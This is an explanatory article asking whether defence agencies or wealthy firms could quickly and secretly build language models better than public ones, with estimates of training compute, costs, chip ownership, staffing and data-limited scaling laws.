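# Could defence agencies or large firms quickly build better AI than the public has seen? The evidence on secrecy, resources and lead times

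## What exactly is being claimed?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text and computer code by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all run on such models. A *frontier model* is one that performs at or near the best level known at a given date, and developers sell access to many of their frontier models. Defence and intelligence agencies have large budgets and a long record of keeping technical work secret, and some very rich companies publish little about what they are building. Many people conclude from this that the released models cannot be the best ones. They believe that an agency such as the US National Security Agency (NSA), or a firm with enough money, already has something far better or could build it within months.

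That conclusion runs together four claims:

1. An agency or firm already has a better model than any the public can use, and hides it.
2. An agency or firm without such a model could quickly match a released one.
3. It could quickly build a model better than the released ones.
4. It could do this from a limited amount of data.

Most of these claims can be true while the others are false. A company may keep its best model in-house for months, but that isn't evidence of whether an army could train one. A late starter may reach last year's standard without ever getting ahead.

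"Quickly" can also refer to two lengths of time. *Lead time* is the time from the decision to build a system until the system works. *Lag* is the time between one developer reaching a level of performance and another reaching the same level. A rival that starts today with a lead time of eighteen months will, if all goes well, match today's models in eighteen months, but by then the leaders will probably have newer ones.

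### How developers train a language model

A model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. GPT-NeoX-20B, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2022, has 20 billion. The parameters start out random, so at first the model's output is gibberish. The developers split a huge body of text into *tokens*, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word, and run them through the model. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then adjusts the parameters very slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely. This long first stage of training, called *pre-training*, repeats the process across trillions of tokens.

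OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the other techniques in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes out of this one simple process. The yardstick he proposes for it is *perplexity*, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* explains as a measure of how well a model predicts the next token on average. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually stood at position i in a text of N tokens, then

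perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ ).

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

*Training compute* is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At a fixed model size, twice the text means twice the arithmetic, which makes it hard to discuss data and computing power separately. Compute is still an imperfect measure of ability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, who thinks perplexity is a better guide because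 much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A secret programme with a much more efficient method could therefore get by with less hardware than its rivals.

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text fluently but is a poor assistant. *Post-training* develops it further, either with a far smaller set of chosen examples (fine-tuning) or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards the successful attempts. The gains can be large. According to Mint's summary, Pachocki himself concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, drastically raises capability without improving perplexity. So a developer who starts from somebody else's pre-trained model skips the long first stage and may still improve the model.

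Starting from another developer's model is often easy, because some developers publish their models' parameters. Anyone can download, run and alter these *open-weight* models. Sometimes parameters are released by accident. In The Record's *The NSA’s research chief on emerging tech* (2023), Gilbert Herrera, then head of the NSA's Research Directorate, said that Facebook's LLaMA model had got out and that people were already modifying it.

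Researchers usually compare models using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark stops being informative once the leading models get nearly everything right, and developers who have seen the questions can train their models to do well on them. A secret model has no public score unless its owner lets outsiders test it.

### General-purpose models and narrow systems

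All four claims concern general-purpose models, which can draft a contract, find a bug in a program and translate a letter without separate training for each. Much military AI is narrow, meaning that each system does one job. The Pentagon's Project Maven, for example, was meant to spot vehicles in drone video.

Fortune (2024) described both specialised and general-purpose systems. Rhombus Power, a contractor, had built a system to track people and objects and predict what adversaries would do. It used more than 5,000 data streams in 250 languages, which the company had collected over more than ten years. For general-purpose work, Microsoft was offering the intelligence agencies OpenAI's GPT-4, a commercial model that the public had been using for over a year.

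In narrow work, private data can put an agency ahead of everyone else. No software company has a navy's sonar recordings, and without them even the best AI researchers would struggle to build a better submarine detector. The data need not be secret, since Rhombus gained its advantage by assembling streams that were all open-source. The NSA holds even more data. Schneier's *Interview with the Head of the NSA’s Research Directorate* quotes a passage from MIT Technology Review saying that the agency has so much that sifting all of it for what is valuable can be nearly impossible. That is a good reason to expect the NSA to have unusual tools for sorting intercepts, but a poor reason to expect it to have a better general-purpose model, whose range comes from the breadth of its training text. It helps to ask whether a secret military AI in the news would beat a public model at a task it wasn't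 built for, because such stories are usually not about that kind of general ability.

### A better model already exists in secret

One popular version of this claim is about Palantir, a US company that sells data-analysis software to armies and businesses. In 2023 it launched a platform that connects language models to a customer's own data. The models it advertised for the defence version were small ones that anyone could download: Google's FLAN-T5, EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B and Databricks' Dolly, according to *Integrated AI*. In online discussions, some commenters supposed that Palantir also had bigger, classified models. Others doubted that Palantir or the government employed people who could train them. Still others answered that neither would need to train one, since they could license a trained model and fine-tune it. One commenter added that classified projects leave no public credits,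 so the lack of known military breakthroughs in AI proves little. That is fair, but it isn't evidence that the bigger models exist.

The public evidence about Palantir fits the licensing theory. *Never Fight The Last War*, a 2023 forum post, described the product as a set of interfaces and agent-management tools with no model beyond existing open-source ones. Fortune (2026) reported in March that losing Claude would force Palantir to retool its platform around other models in the middle of a contract. Replacing Claude would be easier if Palantir had a stronger classified model.

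Licensing does produce models that the public never sees. According to AFCEA, an association for people who work in military communications and intelligence, engineers first fine-tune an existing model on unclassified military material to teach it the vocabulary and the format of a briefing. They then train it on curated libraries of classified data, using a system with no internet connection. The resulting model contains information that no public model has, but its general ability still comes mainly from the original developer's pre-training.

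A restricted version of a model is also not necessarily more capable than the public one. NextGen Defense reports that Claude Gov, which Anthropic built for national-security customers, refuses less often when users give it classified material. This difference in permissions does not show whether Claude Gov reasons better than the public version of Claude.

The claim is much better supported for the AI companies themselves. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen unnamed sources, who told her that both companies hold unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. Anonymous insiders can exaggerate, and many of these wanted their employers to slow down. But part of the account can be checked, because there is public evidence of some of the withheld models. Mills mentions that an Anthropic mathematician,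 with the help of an unreleased version of Claude, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had stood for more than 150 years. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which does not deny that such models exist. So companies at the frontier do have better models than they sell, but this does not show that an agency or a rich firm outside the frontier has one too.

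The best evidence for a hidden government model would be a score from an independent tester, or a piece of work that no released model could have produced. Purchases of commercial AI are weak evidence against such a model, because an agency could buy chatbots for its office staff and keep something better for a small group. This evidence is stronger when the agency uses the purchased model for sensitive work. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Claude had been one of the only language models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks until a dispute with the department.

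Surprise among people who ought to know about a secret lead is also evidence against one. Herrera ran the largest research organisation in the US clandestine community, and part of its job is to protect the agency from technological surprise. In May 2023 he told The Record that AI was "developing at a level much faster than I ever expected". That would be an odd thing to say if his own laboratory were years ahead, although an official with a secret to protect might say the same, and the remark is more than three years old.

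In *Where would I hide a military AI project?* (2012), a blogger imagines being a senior NSA bureaucrat who wants to build advanced AI in secret. AI experiments "take a lot of power and produce a lot of heat", and the blogger ends by wondering how to disguise this. The more electricity a frontier model needs, the more strongly the absence of any unexplained data centre suggests that no such model is being hidden.

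### An outsider could quickly match a released model

The same blogger was confident that the AI could be built. Google had just shown a system that learned to recognise cats, and the blogger expected AI on the level of a mouse within the decade. The imagined bureaucrat adds a few hundred million dollars a year to a secret budget, builds a data centre and reaches the mouse level in six years. The know-how costs almost nothing, because Google publishes much of its AI research and the NSA could probably obtain the rest.

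This plan assumes that the money is trivial for a state and that the method is public. Both assumptions were reasonable in 2012, but they need checking again for any later date. By May 2023, few of OpenAI's competitors had the resources to build something like GPT-4, according to The Intercept (2023). Herrera said, as MeriTalk reported, that making a large language model has a high cost of entry, while anybody with a home laptop can do remarkable things with an open-source one. Loose claims about how easy AI has become often take what is true of working with an existing model on a laptop and apply it to building a large one in a data centre.

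The evidence on matching comes from dated cases. If developers with money but no head start have repeatedly reached a known standard within a year or so of deciding to try, the claim is sound for organisations like them. If well-funded efforts have stalled, money alone is not enough. For the claim to apply to an agency, the agency would also need whatever made the successful firms succeed, which may include staff it cannot hire at government pay. Development time has to be measured from the decision to build, because measuring from a product's announcement makes newcomers look faster than they were.

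### An outsider could quickly do better

Developers trying to catch up with the best existing model know the target is reachable, and they can hire people who have already reached it. They can also train their model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called *distillation*. These advantages are of little use to a developer trying to surpass the best existing model, so a short lag is weak evidence that an outsider could take the lead.

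*IV. The Project* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) is the best-known prediction that a state will lead in AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, expected that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work. He thought it would probably be a joint venture in which the leading laboratories merged more or less voluntarily and a few hundred of their researchers moved to a secure site. He did not expect the Pentagon to outdo the companies. A state that absorbed the leading laboratories would have the best AI, whether or not a defence agency could have built it alone.

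Small firms make a different kind of claim. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the start-up Noeri, which says it has shown that a small model can beat frontier models far more cheaply by directing other models and software tools. If those other models include frontier models, Noeri has found a better way to use existing frontier models, which is valuable but is not the same as building a better one. To show that it had built a better one, a newcomer would have to come top on tests it had not seen, across many kinds of task, with a model it had pre-trained itself.

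### Limited data would be enough

"Limited data" can mean a small set of examples added to a model that somebody else has already trained. In that sense the claim is true and ordinary, because it refers to fine-tuning, including the classified kind AFCEA describes. Noeri's statement that its models solve hard problems "in far fewer attempts" also seems to fit this sense, since it concerns how a model improves through practice, not how much text it was trained on beforehand.

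The claim is remarkable only if it means pre-training from scratch on a small body of text and matching frontier models. Against this, Ruthenis, writing on a forum, argues that deep learning (the family of methods behind all these models) needs much more data than a human does to develop a given capability. That is one writer's assessment of current methods, and humans show that learning from less data is possible in principle. But an agency that had worked out how to do it in a machine would have made a scientific discovery, which a large budget does not guarantee.

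A convincing demonstration would be a model that matches the leaders on a wide range of benchmarks after training on a small corpus, with no distillation at any stage. Distillation matters because text written by a stronger model carries over some of what that model learned from its own trillions of tokens, so a model trained on a small dataset of such text can indirectly benefit from a very large one.

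## How much computing power, money and skill does a frontier model take?

A developer that cannot build on an existing model has to do all the pre-training itself. Companies seldom publish what that costs, but anyone who knows how many parameters a model has and how much text it was trained on can estimate the number of calculations, and from that the number of chips, the electricity and the cost of renting the chips.

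### From parameters to chips

Researchers write the rule of six operations per parameter per token as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. To predict a token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. The training software then needs about twice as much arithmetic again to find out how to adjust the parameters, which brings the total to six. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and read 300 billion tokens, so

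C ≈ 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

Many newer models are *mixture-of-experts* models, in which only part of the network works on each token, so N should count only the parameters used for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times as much as GPT-3.

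The compute that a cluster of chips can deliver is

C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time in seconds.

An Nvidia H100, the chip that most leading developers were buying in 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and some break down. *Utilisation* is the fraction of peak speed that remains. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, assume 40% for large training runs. On that assumption, 10,000 H100s running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) deliver

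10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is somewhat more than the 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates for GPT-4. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same 100 days would need about 145,000 H100s. Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and supporting equipment, so the site would need about 200 megawatts. Pilz and colleagues report similar power use per chip for Colossus, a cluster owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. In March 2025 it had 200,000 chips and required about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 American households.

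The table below shows the same calculation for four models, assuming each had to finish training in 100 days on H100s at 40% utilisation. The last column assumes a rent of $2 per chip-hour, which Epoch AI describes as the general industry level for 2024.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed | Power | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.15 × 10²³ | 91 | 0.13 MW | $0.4 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 950 | 1.3 MW | $4.6 million |
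| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6,100 | 8.5 MW | $29 million |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 200 MW | $700 million |

A large defence ministry could afford any of these rental costs, and repeating an old result keeps getting cheaper. For the last row, the hard part is getting that many chips to work together on one job.

Training for longer is a poor substitute for having more chips. The 10,000 H100s in the example would take almost four years to match the computation xAI used to train Grok 4, and the resulting model would be badly out of date. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. But chips and methods improve during a run, so beyond a certain length a developer would do better to start later with better chips and methods.

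Inexperience also raises the hardware bill, because a team that achieves lower utilisation needs more chips. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilisation of only 15% to 35% for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, and less for reinforcement learning. At 20% utilisation, training Grok 4 in 100 days would take 290,000 H100s.

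### The largest known runs

In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed the training run for Grok 4, a model from July 2025, as the largest known. There is no public figure for the training compute of the closed frontier models of 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes its data on such models as limited after early 2025.

Even the older estimates are imprecise. Epoch AI inferred from the test scores of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 that training it took 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In a separate analysis, based partly on satellite images of a data centre in Arizona, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, that would be 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or two to nine times the first estimate. Epoch AI considers the evidence about the cluster better than the evidence from test scores.

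Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, frontier training runs would grow 25-fold while a new project spent two years getting started. One more year at that rate after Grok 4 would bring them to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take about 720,000 H100s running for 100 days. The data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, already has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. It draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion.

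The existence of such a site doesn't mean that anyone has devoted all of it to one model. Developers sometimes train a new flagship with less compute than the one before. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, though it probably used more to develop GPT-5 overall once experiments are included.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million and finds that the cost of such runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. On that trend, the most expensive run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) charts more recent estimates from Epoch AI's database and finds that the record cost had risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 by July 2026, which suggests about $400 million. The $700 million in the table is higher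 mainly because it is based on rental prices. Cottier and colleagues counted electricity and the hardware's loss of value during the run, and found that using rental prices instead roughly doubled the result.

All of these figures are for models whose training somebody outside the company could estimate, so the true record may well be higher.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek-V3 is the usual example of a strong model built cheaply. DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.576 million when comparable training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions, and many people concluded that almost any organisation could now afford to build frontier AI.

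*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments that are considering a national language model, lists 2.788 million hours on H800 chips for DeepSeek's training run. At the assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run cost about $5.6 million. DeepSeek had 2,048 of these chips, so the run lasted about 57 days. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied a general compute formula to the published design and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours. That is close to what DeepSeek reported, and there is no good reason to think the company invented its number. The paper concludes that DeepSeek's model follows the known relation between model size, data and compute.

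The $5.6 million covers the rent for one successful run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* itself says the figure excludes earlier research and *ablation* experiments, in which researchers remove or change one part of a design to see whether it matters. *How DeepSeek Did It* says the figure also leaves out salaries, buying and labelling data, and failed runs.

It also leaves out the price of the machines. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware for Colossus cost $7 billion, or about $35,000 per chip including servers and networking. At that price, 2,048 chips would cost around $70 million. The gap between the cost of the hardware and the cost of the run was wider for GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues estimate that its hardware cost $800 million to buy, twenty times their $40 million estimate for the run. A developer can rent instead, but only if somebody else already owns a suitable cluster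 and is willing to give it up for months.

Experiments are usually the largest computing cost left out of figures for a final training run. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with three companies' total spending on compute for research and development. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024, and for 12.3% and 22.6% of spending at the much smaller Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on trial runs, generating artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models. If DeepSeek's spending followed a similar pattern, one $5.6 million final run would imply total compute spending of roughly $25 million to $58 million. That range is only illustrative, since DeepSeek was not one of the three companies.

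The OpenAI numbers also include a projection for the last quarter, because they come from documents that the company showed to investors in September 2024. Cottier and colleagues estimated a much smaller multiple, with total compute at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. But they counted only the work that led to one model, and based the estimate on models from the GPT-3 period. The higher ratios are probably the better guide for an agency starting from nothing, because it would have to build a whole research programme before it had any model.

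A serious counterargument is that if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a latecomer who already knows can skip much of that spending. Denain and Wu looked for this effect. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits the argument, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on a video model whose cost is very uncertain, and without that model the share falls to about 12%. Because they have only three companies to compare and the error bars are wide, Denain and Wu regard the question as open.

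Staff are the other big cost. Cottier and colleagues estimate that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, or 19% to 33% if company shares are excluded. Government agencies cannot offer shares that may multiply in value, so they would have to attract the same researchers in some other way.

### Who owns the machines

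Governments used to own the best computers for AI. In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which had 27,648 Nvidia chips and needed 13 megawatts of power. Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers and found that companies' share of the total computing power rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The performance of the leading public machines grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, compared with 2.7 for the leading corporate ones.

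By early 2025 the largest known public-sector machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of the computing power of Colossus. At 40% utilisation, El Capitan could deliver about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, seven times the estimate for GPT-4. It would need about eleven months for a run as large as Grok 4's. In theory, then, the US government owns a machine that could train a model well beyond the standard of 2023, if the laboratory suspended its other work and the machine ran this kind of job efficiently. But El Capitan could not keep pace with companies that have several larger sites.

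The dataset relies on public information, and Pilz and colleagues estimate that it captures only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing power. They think it covers governments better than companies, because governments tend to be more open about their projects. This is reasonable for a national laboratory but less so for an intelligence agency. Sales totals would not expose a secret cluster either. By Epoch AI's count, the world had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and a cluster with the equivalent of 145,000 H100s would be less than 1% of that.

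Newer data show ownership becoming more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

However, the leading developers often use chips that other companies own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five developers was using in December 2025, whoever owned it. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and both rented nearly all of it. Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million, though that estimate could be off by more than half a million in either direction. Meta's frontier laboratory had about 1 million and xAI (now SpaceXAI) about 0.6 million.

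An agency would not need to match these totals. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers, and a secret model would have few users. But the other half, equivalent to some 850,000 H100s, is still nearly six times what is needed to complete a run like Grok 4's in 100 days.

OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier using rented computing power, so a newcomer with enough money could presumably rent it too, but it would be bidding against those two companies. Rents rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the original Colossus site and part of its successor, as Epoch AI reported in May. A government could in principle take over machines, but that is a political decision and a much bigger step than adding an item to a secret budget.

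### Skill, and work that has to be done in order

The Colossus deal also shows that chips alone do not make a developer the leader, because xAI had more of them there than it chose to keep. The company had trained Grok 4 on more data than anyone had used for a model before, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked methods its rivals had developed. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University who used to work for the US National Security Council, told Transformer that "algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy". Still, spending brought xAI close to the leaders, much closer than most organisations have come.

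A skilled team can train a strong model with less computing power, as DeepSeek did. *How DeepSeek Did It* reports that DeepSeek-V3 outperformed Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Llama took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, more than eleven times as much as DeepSeek-V3. If an unusually good team needs only a tenth as many chips as another team, a rich agency with an ordinary team is in a weak position.

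DeepSeek published a detailed account of its methods, but a team needs skill and experience to carry them out. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* judged that only three to five other laboratories had done this kind of engineering well, but that others could reproduce the work in time. Much of what a team needs to know never appears in a paper, such as which promising ideas failed at scale or what to do when a run across thousands of chips starts to go wrong. People learn this by doing it, and the quickest way for a newcomer to get that knowledge is to hire them. Meta already had billions of dollars' worth of chips when, according to Epoch AI, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers enormous pay packages in 2025 and delivered soup to some of them by hand.

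Once the team is in place, much of its work has to happen in sequence. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast quoted by Transformer that a developer wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before committing to a long and costly training run. That means testing ideas on small models, checking the best on larger ones and only then training the full-size model. A bigger budget pays for more tests at once, but researchers need the results of one test to choose the next sensibly.

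*Olmo 3* (2025) gives an unusually open account of how much time this takes. The team reported calendar days because it considered a single dollar figure misleading. Training and evaluating the 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s. For the first stage of post-training, the team tried four *learning rates*, which set how strongly each example changes the model, running each on 256 chips for 36 hours. Tests for the next stage, which teaches a model to prefer better answers, should have taken about 18 hours but took several days because the cluster was unstable. Reinforcement learning then needed its own experiments, since theory offers little guidance on the right settings. With more chips, the team could have tried more settings at once, but each stage would still have had to wait for the model from the previous stage.

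The team spent those 56 days applying a recipe it had already worked out. The six-operations rule implies that the chips averaged only about a quarter of their theoretical peak over that period, compared with 40% in the earlier examples. The model was also tiny by frontier standards, with around 1/400 of Grok 4's training compute.

Public institutions have got somewhat further. *Buy versus Build an LLM* reports that the Swiss universities behind Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters, used about 6 million chip-hours to train it from scratch on 15 trillion tokens. That is about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the compute of DeepSeek-V3 but a little over 1% of Grok 4's. The guide also lists a small Google model that developers adapted for Southeast Asian languages in 1,350 chip-hours, or about a week on eight H100s. Most governments that want their own model can afford an adaptation like this, and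 some can afford to train a model like Apertus.

A frontier model takes longer, even when the developer has everything it needs. New hardware can take from a few weeks to about three months to install after it arrives. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's final training run for GPT-4.5 probably lasted from May to September 2024, and OpenAI released the model in February 2025. OpenAI may have spent some of the five months in between on safety tests or waiting for a good moment to launch. Even so, one of the most experienced teams in the world, with its cluster already running, took about nine months from the start of the run to the release, not counting the earlier experiments.

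## Can money and computing power make up for limited data?

An agency with plenty of chips and a good team still needs text to train its model. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), while an organisation that relied on its own documents might have a few billion. Researchers have measured how the amount of text limits a model's quality, and they have found several ways to train models with less.

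### How the amount of text limits a model

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and read between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. The team then fitted a formula to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

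As before, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. L is the *loss*, the natural logarithm of the perplexity, so lower is better. The 1.69 is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows. The third shrinks only as the model is trained on more tokens, so a bigger model does not reduce it.

Suppose a developer has 10 billion tokens. The third term is then 410.7 / 631, or 0.65. Even for a model of unlimited size, whose second term is zero, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.65 = 2.34. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, it gives 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00. These losses correspond to a perplexity of 10.4 for the unlimited model and 7.4 for GPT-3. The unlimited model would need about 140 billion tokens to match GPT-3, because its third term would have to fall to 0.31.

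DeepMind also tested the trade-off directly. It had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. It then used the same amount of computing power to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

The exact numbers in the formula are less reliable than its general shape. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of DeepMind's data points from the colours in a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. The published coefficients were rounded too heavily, and the fitting software had stopped too early. Their own fit was

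L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658.

The table compares the two formulas. "Tokens needed" is the amount of text a model of unlimited size would need to reach the same loss.

| Model | Loss (2022) | Tokens needed (2022) | Loss (2024) | Tokens needed (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited size, 10 billion tokens | 2.34 | 10 billion | 2.28 | 10 billion |
| GPT-3 | 2.00 | 140 billion | 2.01 | 110 billion |
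| Llama 3.1 405B, 15 trillion tokens | 1.82 | 3.2 trillion | 1.89 | 1.4 trillion |

The last row is the least reliable, since it applies both formulas to thirty times more text than DeepMind used. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula's predictions get worse the further it is extrapolated beyond the compute of the training runs it was fitted to. Still, under both formulas, no amount of hardware lets a model match GPT-3 after a single pass through 10 billion tokens.

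Hoffmann and colleagues never ran out of new text, so their formula applies only when a developer trains on each text once.

### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained another 400 or so models to find out what repetition is worth. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times, while a model of the same size read 178 billion different tokens once. The first model's loss was only 0.5% higher. Further passes, or *epochs*, helped less and less. The team described this with a formula for *effective data*, the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

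D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated from the experiments at about 15. Four passes over 10 billion tokens are then worth 37 billion fresh tokens, sixteen passes are worth 105 billion, and no number of passes is worth more than 160 billion.

The apparent match with GPT-3 depends on the figure of 140 billion tokens, which assumed a model of unlimited size. In Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, extra parameters also lose their value, even faster than repeated text does. Ten billion tokens suit a model with 500 to 700 million parameters, and a larger model counts as having at most about 11 billion, whatever its actual size. Putting both limits into DeepMind's formula gives a loss of roughly 2.15 at best. The calculation is rough because it mixes two sets of coefficients, but it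 suggests that repetition alone closes about half the gap to GPT-3.

A model trained too many times on the same text gets worse because it *overfits*, meaning it learns the peculiarities of that text at the expense of patterns that hold elsewhere. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a second pass through the same text was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. On a fixed set of 1 billion tokens, a model with 127 million parameters did best after about 15 passes, and one with 2 billion parameters did best after 4.

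Chai and Xiong predict that, with half a billion unique tokens, a model with 164 million parameters that reads the text about five times will reach the lowest loss. Using more computing power to train a larger model or make more passes gives a worse result. By the six-operations rule, this run takes 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one H100 can perform in under two hours. A developer with very little text who uses ordinary training methods therefore soon reaches the point where spending more on computing doesn't help.

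### Paying for better use of the text

Other methods raise that ceiling. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens with unlimited computing power. They first increased *weight decay*, which discourages memorisation by shrinking all the parameters slightly at every training step. With this change, bigger models kept improving where they had previously overfitted, though the largest needed about thirty times the usual weight decay.

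The team then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. This *ensemble* did better than a single model with the same total number of parameters, probably because each member learns somewhat different patterns. An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard method would have done with 3.75 times as much text. Kim and colleagues estimated that this multiple could reach at most 5.17, by extrapolating to an infinite number of infinitely large models. The standard method already included repeating the text, so these gains are in addition to those from repetition.

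Under the paper's rule of thumb for ensembles, each of the five models reads the text 16 times, which takes 80 times as much computation as one such model reading it once. With 10 billion tokens and the same proportions, a developer would train five models of 70 billion parameters each, using about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about as much, and the ensemble might come close to GPT-3 if the gains held up on so much more text.

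The same recipe would be impractical at the scale of Llama 3. A 3.75-fold saving would reduce its 15 trillion training tokens to 4 trillion. In the same proportions, the five models would have 28 trillion parameters each and need about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train, a hundred times as much as Grok 4. Using smaller models would lose part of the data saving.

Researchers disagree about whether the gains last at larger scales. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens, saw similar savings throughout and expect them to continue. But in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and found that repeated text was worth less to larger models and to models that already had plenty of text. Their formula implies that, for a model with 3 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, endless repetition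 is worth only about as much as adding new text twice the length of the original, compared with 15 times in the 2023 formula.

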